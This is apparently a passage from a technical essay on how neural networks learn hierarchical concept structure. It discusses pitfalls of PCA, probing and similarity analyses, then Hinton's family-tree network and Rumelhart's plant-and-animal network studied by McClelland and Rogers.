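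The second and third components also have equal strength, so their order is arbitrary. The choice of directions is arbitrary too, since any two perpendicular directions in the same plane work equally well. Rotating them by 45° gives a second component with the canary and the oak on one side and the salmon and the rose on the other. This grouping is meaningless, but an analyst could probably still find an interpretation for it.

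Balanced trees have many such ties, because all the splits at one level have the same strength. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, therefore compare whole sets of components. If the columns of U are the top k components of the network's Gram matrix and the columns of V are the top k that a tree predicts, each scaled to length 1, the alignment is

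g(k) = (1/k) × ‖UᵀV‖²

which adds up the squared overlaps between the two sets and divides by k. In the four-item example, comparing the top two components before and after the 45° rotation gives (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75. Comparing all three gives 1. Unfortunately, so would any other centred set of four distinct items that needs three dimensions, since three components then cover every possible difference among them. For this reason Nava and Wyart, whose trees have 15 words, subtract k/15, the alignment one would expect from random directions.

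### When variance and distance mislead

PCA and similarity matrices give more weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what the network relies on most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right on new examples. Yet in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, so the top components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost nothing for the hard one. Similarity matrices also failed to reveal the hard feature, since networks trained on only that feature did not look especially similar to one another. The gap in variance arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it. A broad split may therefore dominate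 a plot partly because the network learned it early.

Preprocessing can erase a tree or create one. Whitening, a common first step, rescales the data so that every component has the same variance. Applied to the four living things alone, it would change the components' shares of the variance from 60%, 20% and 20% to a third each and make all six distances equal. In the simulations of *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025), whitening made similarity-matrix comparison worse at picking the correct model under all three ways of generating the data, but made no difference to regression, which predicts the responses directly from the features. Nava and Wyart whiten their language-model vectors, but they use the variances of the whole vocabulary and report similar results without whitening. Rounding can have the opposite effect. *Fast, Linear Time, m-Adic Hierarchical Clustering for Search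 and Retrieval* (2011) reports that data on 20,000 chemicals became almost perfectly ultrametric when rounded to one digit, mostly because the triangles became equilateral, which gives a tree without categories, as with random points in a space with very many dimensions.

Even with no preprocessing, two networks that do the same job can have different similarity matrices. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four units that respond to directions around a circle. The units' preferred directions are 90° apart, and each unit responds to anything less than 90° from its preference. If four test directions, also 90° apart, line up with these preferences, each activates one unit, and all four patterns are 1.41 apart. If the preferences are 45° off, each direction activates two units, and the patterns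 are spaced like the corners of a square, with neighbours 1 apart and opposites 1.41 apart. An analyst would find four unrelated items in the first network and a ring in the second, though a linear formula can recover the direction perfectly from either and neither holds more information. This is a good reason to test more items and to repeat the analysis on several networks trained from different random starts.

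### Matches that arise by chance

Shuffling the labels shows how well a network would match a taxonomy by chance. The analyst keeps the representations fixed, reassigns the labels at random, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The test is useless with four items, because they can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a third of shuffles reproduce the correct tree. Eight items can be arranged in 315 ways in a tree with two branches at every level, so a perfect match by chance is rare.

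A better fit than the shuffles shows that the representations are related to the taxonomy, but not that they form a tree. Given enough items, a ring with the canary next to the salmon and the oak next to the rose would also fit better than most shuffles, so one also has to compare how well other shapes fit.

Chance is a bigger problem for probes, because a probe is trained to fit whatever labels it is given. The four living things sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a flat plane can separate any group of them from the rest, so a linear probe can learn "canary or oak" as perfectly as "animal". A linear probe on a layer of 4,000 units can likewise fit any labels for 500 words, unless the words' points are arranged in some special way. Its accuracy on the words it was trained on is therefore not evidence that the network represents a hierarchy.

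Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes learn for themselves. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every distinct word a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes again. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags but evidently let the probe memorise much more. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real and random scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer.

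*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter version of this control. The paper trained probes to predict which of a model's internal states would help it succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes it tested still beat this control. A study of taxonomies could likewise shuffle labels only among words of similar frequency, since general terms such as "animal" may be more common than specific ones such as "canary".

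The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it says that high selectivity indicates that the representation really encodes the property. The method relies on the assumption that only the probe can supply the random answers, but a representation that identifies each word makes any list of answers easier to learn. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests had suggested that it learned the least on its own.

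For taxonomies, holding out whole branches is a more direct safeguard. If the training words include "robin" and "sparrow", a probe for "animal" will classify "canary" correctly just because its representation is close to theirs. A harder test is to train the probe on fish, mammals, trees and flowers, then try it on birds. Success suggests that the network represents something animals have in common, but failure is less informative because the network might represent birds as animals along a direction that didn't help the probe classify the training words.

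### What was there before training

An analysis can find structure in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights for comparison. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, far more accurately than chance, but no layer gave significantly better results than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the random copies.

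Random networks score well because information in the input can survive a pass through random layers. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the input vectors for place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and they still accounted for about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and only that difference can be credited to their training.

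The same reasoning applies to hierarchies. If a language model's input vectors already place canaries near robins, a tree in a later layer may be inherited from them, so the comparison should keep the input vectors and randomise only the later weights. Randomising everything, including the input vectors, tests instead whether training produced the tree anywhere in the network. If none of 20 random networks scores as high as the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the check need not take much compute. Sparse autoencoders, which pick out interpretable features without labels, need the same check because they too find plausible features in random networks.

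Running the same analysis on the raw inputs and the targets also helps show where a hierarchy came from. One-hot inputs contain no taxonomy, but the target properties in our example do. If a hidden layer shows the same splits as the targets, the network preserved a hierarchy that the targets already contained.

### Changing the activity

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Lampinen and colleagues call a pattern a representation only if one can decode the information from it and changing the pattern also changes the network's behaviour in the expected way.

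If the network has learned a hierarchy, pushing the canary's pattern towards the plants should make "can move" less likely and "has roots" more likely. Pushing it towards the salmon should make "can fly" less likely without affecting "can move". The invented two-unit network from the first section behaves this way. Lowering the canary's second hidden activation from 0.8 to 0.1 cuts "can fly" from 0.88 to 0.03 and leaves "can move" at 0.96.

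Interventions can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching off one unit changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone. Switching on either unit while the input is off does change the output, which shows that both are connected to it. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which changes will expose such backups. Some methods also search for the directions to change, and a flexible enough search can find directions that seem to work even in a random network. An intervention on a supposed "bird" direction therefore needs the same comparison with an untrained network as a probe does.

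## Family trees learned from statements about relatives

Hinton's 1981 network could treat two elephants alike only because a person had given them similar patterns. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes a network that learned its own patterns from facts about relatives in two invented families. The hierarchy was therefore a family tree rather than a taxonomy.

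One family is English and the other Italian. Each has 12 people in three generations, and the two trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria is married to James, and they have two children, Colin and Charlotte. Arthur is married to Margaret, and Jennifer is married to Charles.

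Each fact consists of a person, a relation and the answer. For example, given "Colin" and "aunt", the answer is Margaret and Jennifer. The 12 relations are father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. With 24 people, there are 288 possible questions, but only 104 have an answer in the tree. Christopher's father, for example, isn't in it. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and kept the other four for testing.

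### Five layers

| Layer | Units | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 for the person, 12 for the relation | Takes the question as two one-hot inputs |
| 2 | 6 for the person, 6 for the relation | Represents the person and the relation separately |
| 3 | 12 | Combines the two |
| 4 | 6 | Represents the answer |
| 5 | 24 | Gives the answer, with one unit per person |

To ask about Colin's aunts, a researcher switches on the input units for "Colin" and "aunt". After training, the output units for Margaret and Jennifer should be above 0.8 and the other 22 below 0.2. The inputs don't indicate anyone's age, sex or nationality.

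The six person units in the second layer form a bottleneck, since all information about the first person has to pass through them. The weights started as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3, and backpropagation adjusted them after each sweep through the 100 facts. Hinton also used weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.2% after each adjustment, so only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large.

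After 1,500 sweeps the network answered all 100 training questions correctly. The 1,500 figure may be a mistake. Blank (1997), in *Learning to See Analogies*, rebuilt the network and needed about 15,000 sweeps, and cites an earlier replication that also suggested the figure was off by a factor of ten.

### What the six units encoded

With one-hot inputs, each person has only six weights into the bottleneck, so Hinton could interpret the units from those weights. The first unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most units did not depend on nationality, so Colin's pattern was very similar to that of Alfonso, his Italian counterpart.

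These features make the facts easier to compute. Victoria's father, for example, must be a man one generation up, with the same nationality and from the same branch, which leaves only Christopher. The same rule identifies Andrew as James's father, and it works for the Italians too. Hinton calls a rule of this kind a micro-inference. It lets one unit in the central layer help with many facts instead of storing only one.

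None of the six units encoded the person's sex. According to Hinton, the relation already determines the sex of the answer, so the network gains little from knowing the sex of the person in the question. One of the six relation units encoded the sex of the answer. If the relations had included "spouse", the first person's sex would have helped to predict the answer, and Hinton expected more pressure to encode it. The network therefore represented the features that were useful for these questions, which may not be the ones a person would list first.

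The bottleneck must have encoded more than the three features. Arthur and his sister Victoria share a nationality, a generation and a branch, but the network has to distinguish them to output the correct spouse for each.

### Coordinates instead of groups

Generation and branch give a person's position in a family tree. They are evidence that the network recovered structure from separate facts, but they don't form groups within groups. If a difference in nationality and a difference of one generation each count as one step, Christopher, his son Arthur and their Italian counterparts form a grid, which fails both tests for a tree, as the grid of species and sex does.

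This is a sensible way to represent two families of the same shape. If the network had put each nationality in its own cluster and arranged the people inside each cluster independently, it would have had to learn every rule twice. But this representation makes the experiment only indirect evidence that networks learn taxonomies.

Hinton designed the bottleneck and the weight decay, and used two families with matching trees, which made shared features useful. None of these choices specifies generation or branch. The bottleneck encouraged economical representations, but its six units could form 64 on-off patterns, enough to give each of the 24 people an arbitrary code. The weights Hinton shows all come from training with weight decay, so they can't be used to tell how clear the features would have been without it.

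### Four test questions

Hinton trained the network twice from different random starts and tested it on the four remaining facts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. An answer counted as right only if the correct output units were above 0.5 and all the others below, so the network was unlikely to get one right by chance. Simple associations between names would have favored wrong answers, because during training the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one.

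This is good evidence that the network generalised, but four questions are too few to measure how well. A network that was right 60% of the time would get all four about one time in eight. In a recent re-run, cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, networks trained from ten random starts averaged only 1.9 out of 4. The re-run shows how much the result can vary, but it isn't a fair estimate of the original network's accuracy, because it used a slightly different tree and different training settings, and four of its ten networks never learned all the training facts.

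### Adding someone new

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2003) raised a more basic objection in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*. If you hear that Dweezil is Moon's sibling, you know at once that Moon is Dweezil's sibling, even if you have never heard of either. Marcus argues that Hinton's network can't make this inference.

Because of the training rule, a network taught that Moon is Dweezil's sibling can't infer that Dweezil is Moon's sibling. Each new person needs a new input unit and a new output unit. Training with Dweezil as the input changes the weights from Dweezil's input unit and those into Moon's output unit. Moon's input unit is off, so its weights stay at their random starting values, and Dweezil's output unit learns only to stay off. Answering who Moon's sibling is depends on these last two units.

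Marcus demonstrated the problem on a smaller task, training a network to copy four binary digits from examples in which the last digit was always 0. Given 1111, the network generally returned 1110, where most people would answer 1111. Marcus acknowledges that the network's answer is mathematically justifiable, because a final 1 never occurred in training. In a second experiment, the network still failed to copy 1111 even though it also learned to invert all 16 possible inputs, which gave it plenty of practice with a 1 in every position.

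The objection doesn't invalidate Hinton's published results, because all of his test questions were about people who appeared in many training facts. But it does mean the results show only that the network learned rules that apply to the 24 people in the trees, not a rule for "father" that applies to anyone.

Marcus doesn't argue that neural networks are incapable of such rules. If a single unit represents a number by its level of activation, one connection with a weight of 1 copies any number, including numbers absent from training. According to *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021), success on new items likewise depends on how the algorithm receives its inputs and how it is trained. With one-hot inputs, the input for a new person shares no active unit with the input for anyone the network has learned about.

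### One vector for each person

Part of the trouble is that Hinton's network uses different units for a person in a question and the same person in an answer, so what it learns about the person in one role may not carry over to the other. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, avoided this by giving each person a single vector for both roles. Each relation is a matrix, and multiplying it by a person's vector should give a vector close to the answer's.

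Training adjusts all the vectors and matrices together. If a is the person in the question, b a correct answer and R the relation's matrix, the method maximises

G = Σ (1/C) × log( e^(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σᵥ e^(−‖Ra − v‖²) )

where the outer sum runs over the training facts, the inner one over everyone in the trees, and C is the number of correct answers to the question. The fraction is close to 1 when Ra lies much nearer to b than to anyone else.

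An invented example shows how this could solve the Dweezil problem. Suppose training on other families has given "sibling" a matrix that keeps the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second. If Moon is at (2, 0.5), the fact that Dweezil is Moon's sibling places Dweezil at (2, −0.5). Applying the same matrix to Dweezil's position gives (2, 0.5), which is Moon's position, so the model can infer that Moon is Dweezil's sibling without being trained on that fact.

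Paccanaro and Hinton ran a similar test with the numbers 1 to 10 in *Extracting Distributed Representations of Concepts and Relations from Positive and Negative Propositions*. The relations were operations such as "add 3". The vectors for the numbers formed a spiral, and each operation was roughly a rotation combined with a change of length. When the training data left out the number 7, the answers that should have been 7 landed together in a gap on the spiral. The researchers then trained the system on one fact, that 6 plus 1 is 7. This put 7 in the gap, and the system answered every other question about 7 correctly.

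This is a strong reply to the objection, because one fact about a new item was enough to determine the other facts about it. But numbers are an unusually regular case, since every operation moves along the same line. One fact about a new relative would often not be enough to place that relative in the family tree. The method's design also helps, because a human designer chose to give each item one vector and each relation one matrix.

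Linear Relational Embedding generalises better than Hinton's original network on the family trees. Counting each correct answer separately gives 112 facts instead of 104, because Colin, Charlotte and their Italian counterparts each have two uncles and two aunts. In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton held out one fact per relation for testing and another for tuning, and trained on the remaining 88. They also used questions without an answer in the tuning, so that the system could respond "don't know" when a result was too far from every person's representation. The system then handled all 288 questions correctly.

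On a larger tree, taken from the real family of one of the researchers, almost all of the network's errors came from treating any son of a person's parents as that person's brother, which makes a man his own brother. Nothing in the training facts ruled this out. If the rules were stored explicitly, a programmer could correct the mistake by requiring the two people to be different.

### Matching one family to another

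Before Marcus's book appeared, Blank tried another approach with a program called Analogator, which doesn't receive the names of the relations. It receives a pair of people from one family, such as Victoria and Penelope, with Victoria marked. It then receives a pair from another family, such as Angela and Pierro, and has to identify which of them corresponds to Victoria. The answer is Angela, because each woman is the daughter in her pair.

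On Hinton's two families, Analogator learned from 1,000 of the 1,008 possible comparisons and got the other eight right. This is a weak test because its training already covered nearly all the correspondences. Analogator failed when Blank removed every comparison between the English and Italian families.

Blank then used six families of six people each. He trained Analogator on comparisons of the English and African families with each of the other four, but never with each other. On the 104 comparisons between those two families, Analogator got 88.5% right. Blank compares this with 2.8% (1 in 36) for random guessing. But the program's input includes the two people it has to choose between, so 50% is a fairer baseline, and the result is still well above it.

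Analogator can therefore transfer a correspondence to two families it has never compared. But everyone in both families appeared in other training examples, so this doesn't answer the objection about Dweezil and Moon.

### A whole tree from single links

Some of Hinton's facts, such as those about uncles and nieces, skipped over an intermediate relative. A harder test is to train a network only on direct links and see whether it represents the whole tree. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and to Mamba, another kind of sequence model.

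The main graph, called a path-star, is a tree in which many separate paths of equal length run outwards from one root. In each training example for the links, the model is given one node and has to predict a neighbour. The learned vector for the last node on a path was more similar to that of the first node on the same path than to those of first nodes on other paths, although no training example contained both. The model could have solved the task with a lookup table and arbitrary vectors that contained nothing about the graph.

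This arrangement helps with a task that should be very difficult, naming the first node after the root when given only the end of a path. With a lookup table, the model would have to trace the path back one link at a time, and training that rewards only the final answer gives no guidance on the intermediate steps. If the vectors group each path together, the model only has to compare the possible first nodes and pick the one most similar to the end node. Models trained on all the links and on the answers for 75% of the paths reached up to 100% accuracy on the remaining paths, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

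The path-finding task isn't what produced the geometry, because it also appeared in models trained on nothing but the links. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Lack of room for a lookup table can't be the cause. The same small networks learned the links by lookup when the researchers froze the node vectors.
- Nor is a lookup table harder to find. On a tiny graph it took two training steps, compared with about 100 for the geometry.
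- The geometry isn't much more compact either. For sparse graphs such as these, a lookup table needs at most twice as much information.

Geometry also arose in wide models without weight decay. This makes it less likely that Hinton's network needed its bottleneck and weight decay to find any structure, though the two experiments are too different for this to be conclusive.

Graph theory offers a partial explanation. Let A be the table with a 1 for every pair of linked nodes, and D the table with each node's number of links on the diagonal. In a simple two-layer model, training arranges the nodes along the top eigenvectors of A − D. Each eigenvector assigns a value to every node, and multiplying it by A − D only scales those values by a constant. In the top eigenvectors, the values change as gradually as possible from each node to its neighbours.

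Take a grandparent with two children who each have one child, and train only on the four parent–child links. Apart from the solution that gives everyone the same value, the top eigenvector is:

| First grandchild | First child | Grandparent | Second child | Second grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

Multiplying by A − D replaces each value with the sum of its neighbours' values minus its own, taken one neighbour at a time. For the first grandchild this is 0.59 − 0.95 = −0.36, or about −0.38 times the original value, and the other four values change by the same factor. This single coordinate separates the two branches and puts the cousins at opposite ends, even though no training fact mentions cousins.

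The two-layer model tended to learn these broad patterns even when each node had 100 coordinates, far more than it needed. Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't know why deeper models, which could use a lookup table, develop a similar geometry. The transformers' geometry was less tidy, and the researchers suspect it is mixed with some lookup.

The geometry is less like a taxonomy than it may seem. A path-star branches only at the root, so its paths are groups with no subgroups, although the researchers also report success on a tree with more branching. In its simplest form, the model scores a pair of nodes by the inner product of their vectors, which, like distance, is the same in either order. On the large graphs, the models needed training on each link in both directions before they could find paths. Marcus regards the failure to reverse a learned fact as an error that has persisted for decades.

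### Families described in a prompt

More recent kinship experiments with transformers mostly test something different, because the facts are in the prompt and not in the weights. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) examines pretrained models layer by layer as they process 900 short family stories that take two to ten steps to solve. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) describes each of 500 small families in two ways. In one prompt, Ben is a parent of Eric, Julia and Ben are siblings, and the model has to work out how Julia is related to Eric. The other prompt gives the same links in invented words, such as "nuk" for "is a parent of", after defining them. The correct answer is "aunt" in both, but the models' performance depends on which wording is used.

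A language model can represent an unfamiliar name such as Dweezil as a sequence of word fragments it already has, so it doesn't need a new unit for the name. This answers the literal form of Marcus's objection. But how well a model works out a relation from a prompt is a poor guide to what it has stored about a family, and the two abilities can differ sharply. When earlier researchers put a path-star graph in the prompt, models trained to predict the next word failed to find the path even on tiny graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' models found the path on graphs of thousands of nodes once the links were stored in the weights.

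## A taxonomy of living things learned from facts

Hinton's 1986 network learned about family trees, which aren't taxonomies. Around 1990, David Rumelhart trained a similar network on facts about plants and animals from Quillian's tree. James McClelland and Timothy Rogers later studied this network in detail, and it is still the best-known case of a network that learns to arrange things into a taxonomy without having one built into its architecture.

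### Thirty-two questions

The network covers eight living things: the pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. Each question combines one of these items with one of four relations, called ISA, IS, CAN and HAS, which makes 32 questions. These are the four about the canary:

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Canary ISA | living thing, animal, bird, canary |
| Canary IS | living, yellow |
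| Canary CAN | grow, move, fly, sing |
| Canary HAS | skin, wings, feathers |

Training on the third question starts with switching on the input units for "canary" and "CAN". The "canary" unit sends activation to eight representation units, whose pattern of activity is the network's representation of the canary. This pattern and the "CAN" unit feed into another hidden layer, which feeds into 36 output units. The targets are 1 for "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing", and 0 for the other 32. Backpropagation adjusts the weights slightly, and training moves on to another question. An epoch is one pass through all 32 questions.

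The inputs are one-hot, so the canary starts out no closer to the robin than to the oak. The relation units don't connect to the representation units, so the canary has the same pattern whichever question it appears in.

### Plants and animals separate first

In one run, McClelland and Rogers recorded the eight patterns at three points in training. At epoch 250 the patterns were still much alike, but plants had begun to differ from animals. By epoch 750 birds also differed clearly from fish, and trees from flowers. By epoch 2,500 every item had its own pattern, but the broader groups remained. In another run the same stages came at epochs 50, 100 and 150, so the order is more informative than the timing.

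A cluster diagram of the final patterns joins the canary to the robin and the salmon to the sunfish, then joins the birds to the fish, with all the plants on a separate branch. A two-dimensional projection shows similar groups, with the animals in one region, divided into birds and fish, and the plants in another, divided into trees and flowers.

Clustering produces a tree from any data, so the diagrams alone are weak evidence. It still produced a diagram at epoch 50 of the second run, although Rogers and McClelland describe its structure as weak and random. The distances between groups are better evidence, because measuring them doesn't assume a tree. The distance between plants and animals grew first, then the distances between birds and fish and between trees and flowers, and finally the distance between the canary and the robin. Each distance stayed small for a long time and then grew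 quickly.

Children may learn in a similar order. In some experiments, infants of about seven months respond to broad differences, such as the one between animals and artefacts, before finer ones. Psychologists disagree about whether this reflects knowledge of categories or only of how things look.

### Properties that vary together

McClelland and Rogers explain the order by coherent covariation, their term for the tendency of several properties to be present or absent together across many items. Wings, feathers and flying covary coherently, but being yellow covaries with little else, because the yellow things here are a bird, a fish and a flower.

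Suppose that early in training the four animals have identical patterns and every output is 0.5. Each output unit's δ, which sets the size and direction of the weight changes, is then +0.125 if the animal has the property and −0.125 if it doesn't.

| Property | Canary | Robin | Salmon | Sunfish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can move | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.5 |
| Can fly | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
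| Can sing | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

Because the patterns are identical, training on any of the four animals changes the same weights. For "can move", the changes add up and the network learns quickly. For "can fly", they cancel out. For "can sing", the net change is negative, so training makes the network less likely to answer that any of the animals can sing, including the canary.

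This accounts for the weights from the representation units to the answers, but it doesn't explain why the birds' patterns stay close to the fishes' for so long. Each item has its own weights into the representation units, so its pattern could change immediately. The patterns stay close because a hidden unit's δ depends on the weights that lead forward from it. If those weights don't yet use the difference between birds and fish, almost no correction about flying reaches the representation units.

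This deadlock breaks first between plants and animals because they differ on so many properties. Moving, having skin, having roots and several other properties each push the animals' patterns slightly one way and the plants' the other, and together they open a small gap. The forward weights can then use the gap to predict which items move, which strengthens the correction passing back and widens the gap further. Once the network answers "can move" correctly, that correction fades. By then the animals share a pattern that the plants don't, and the same process can begin to separate birds from fish.

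Rogers and McClelland checked this account by measuring how strongly different properties changed the canary's pattern. Early on, properties that distinguish animals from plants, such as moving, had a larger effect than flying or singing. How many items shared a property mattered much less. Three of the eight items are yellow and only two have wings, yet the network learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that it is yellow.

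The network learns fastest the properties that all items share, such as growing. But these properties push every item's pattern in the same direction, so they do almost nothing to separate the patterns.

The order also matches the order of the principal components of the table of facts, and the mathematics of simpler networks explains why. The first component separates plants from animals, the second birds from fish, and the third trees from flowers. The fourth separates red things from yellow ones, so even facts taken from a taxonomic tree contained some structure that cuts across it.

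The network has no general preference for broad categories. In a larger simulation, it received facts about appearance more often than other facts, and it first grouped things largely by colour, putting the yellow canary, daisy and sunfish together. As it learned the less frequent facts, it regrouped the items into plants and animals.

The order in which the network learns to name things can also differ from the order in which its representations separate them. In another simulation, with 21 items, names such as "bird" and "tree" came up more often in training than "animal" or "robin", roughly as they do in speech to children. The network learned the middle-level names, such as "bird", first, even though its representations had separated plants from animals before they separated birds from fish.

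### Adding a sparrow

Rumelhart tested whether the trained network could apply what it had learned about birds to a new bird. He added an input unit for "sparrow" and trained the network on a single question, "sparrow ISA", with the answers "bird", "animal" and "living thing". Only the weights from the sparrow unit to the representation units could change.

The sparrow ended up with a pattern like those of the robin and the canary. When Rumelhart then tested it with the other relations, the network's outputs indicated that a sparrow can grow, move and fly, and that it has skin, wings and feathers. The outputs for singing and being red, each true of only one of the two birds in the training set, were intermediate. With more birds in the training set, the outputs for such individual properties would probably have been weaker.

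This is close to property inheritance, though the answers are graded, while Quillian's tree would give definite ones. It also avoids the problem Marcus found with adding a person to Hinton's network, because the sparrow appears only in questions and the units for all the answers about it are already trained.

The method doesn't require a category name. Rogers and McClelland point out that one could place an unfamiliar animal the same way after seeing it flap its wings and fly off. Freezing the rest of the network, as Rumelhart did, matters more, because training all the weights hard on one new fact can destroy much of what a network has already learned. McClelland and Rogers suggest that the brain avoids this with a separate, fast-learning system around the hippocampus, which holds new facts while slower learning, the only kind their network models, gradually absorbs them.

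### Leaves on a pine

Pines have needles, so "leaves" is a wrong answer to "pine HAS". During training, however, the activation of "leaves" in response to "pine HAS" rose for a while before falling back. The other three plants have leaves, and while all four plants shared much the same pattern, whatever the network learned about the leaves of those three applied to the pine too. The error disappeared once the pine's pattern was sufficiently distinct.

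Unlike Quillian's tree, the network needs no special arrangement for exceptions, but it gets them wrong for a period during learning. Children sometimes make comparable mistakes, attributing typical properties to things that lack them. Some psychologists take these mistakes as evidence of inborn theories about kinds of things, but the pine example shows that ordinary error correction can also produce such mistakes.

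### Losing the details first

People with semantic dementia, a disease that damages the temporal lobes, gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. They tend to lose specific facts before general ones. One patient, J.L., correctly named a drawing of a swan in September 1991. In March and September 1992 J.L. called it a bird, and in March 1993 an animal.

To imitate the disease, Rogers and McClelland added random noise to the weights leading from the items to the representation units. They did this 50 times at each level of noise and averaged the results. These are the activations for three facts about the canary:

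| Noise | "Can sing" | "Has wings" | "Can move" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

The most general fact survives best, although by a noise level of 3.0 there is little difference between the other two. For naming, the researchers counted the most specific name with an activation above 0.7 as the response. At a noise level of 1.5, 7% of responses were correct but too general, at the level of "bird", and none were at the level of "animal". At 6.0, the figures were 9% and 18%.

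The map of the representations helps explain this. "Animal" is the right answer anywhere in a large region, while "canary" is right only close to the canary's point. A small disturbance can therefore move the canary too far from its point for the network to name it correctly, but leave it within the "animal" region. If the disturbance moves it close to the robin's point, the network calls it a robin. J.L. made similar errors, calling an eagle a duck in 1991.

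The match is only qualitative, and a tree could explain part of it. The neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington suggested in 1975 that patients lose a hierarchy from the bottom up. Another patient, asked to draw a swan from memory, gave it four legs. A damaged network makes a similar mistake when it again gives the pine leaves, but a tree would too if it lost the lower nodes, where the exceptions are stored. The network's main advantage is that it needs no extra explanation for confusions between neighbours, while a tree would need an added reason for a damaged "eagle" node to lead to "duck".

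### Facts copied from a tree

All of the network's training facts came from Quillian's tree, so it is hardly surprising that the network learned a tree. Worse, a quarter of the questions were ISA questions, whose answers name the categories, and 15 of the 36 output units represent names.

The network can learn the hierarchy without the names. Rogers and McClelland trained a larger version on 21 plants and animals using only the IS, CAN and HAS relations. Averaged over five runs, the network still separated plants from animals first, and then separated trees from flowers, and birds, fish and land animals from one another.

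They also replaced the one-hot inputs with lists of visible features, such as colours, wings, legs and petals. These inputs already grouped the items into trees, flowers, birds, fish and land animals, which gave the network some help. But nothing in them grouped the three kinds of animal together or separated them from plants. The network still made that broad division first, so the division must have come from the answers.

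Taking out the word "animal" removes the label but leaves the properties of moving and having skin, which apply to exactly the same items. A critic might also object that skin isn't very noticeable on a fish. Rogers and McClelland reply that the units' names are irrelevant. Replacing "has skin" with "has eyes" wouldn't change the result, because only the pattern of overlap matters. That is true, but it confirms that whoever chose the properties supplied the overlap.

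Even a single property can include a good deal of human judgement. A flounder and a gazelle move in very different ways, yet one output unit, "can move", covers both. Rogers and McClelland accept that such units build in some similarities, but they deny that the units determine which similarities the network uses. A robin and a goat both move, while a robin and a rose can both be red, and nothing in the starting weights favours movement over colour. The network comes to favour movement because so many other properties occur with it.

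This seems a fair defence. The tree was already in the facts, although a few of them didn't fit it, and the network learned it without help from its architecture or the category names. This doesn't show whether a network would find such a tree in material that nobody had sorted into properties, which could be tested with photographs.

### Pictures with flat labels

Jain, Lake and Gureckis found in *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition* (2020) that the network does not need hand-coded features. They trained a network on the raw pixels of pictures and reproduced several of the earlier model's predictions.

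Ordinary image classifiers reverse Rumelhart's arrangement. His inputs were all equally different from one another, and the hierarchy was in the answers. A classifier is trained with one correct label per picture, and mistaking a tabby cat for a truck counts as no worse than mistaking it for another kind of cat, so any hierarchy it learns has to come from the pictures.

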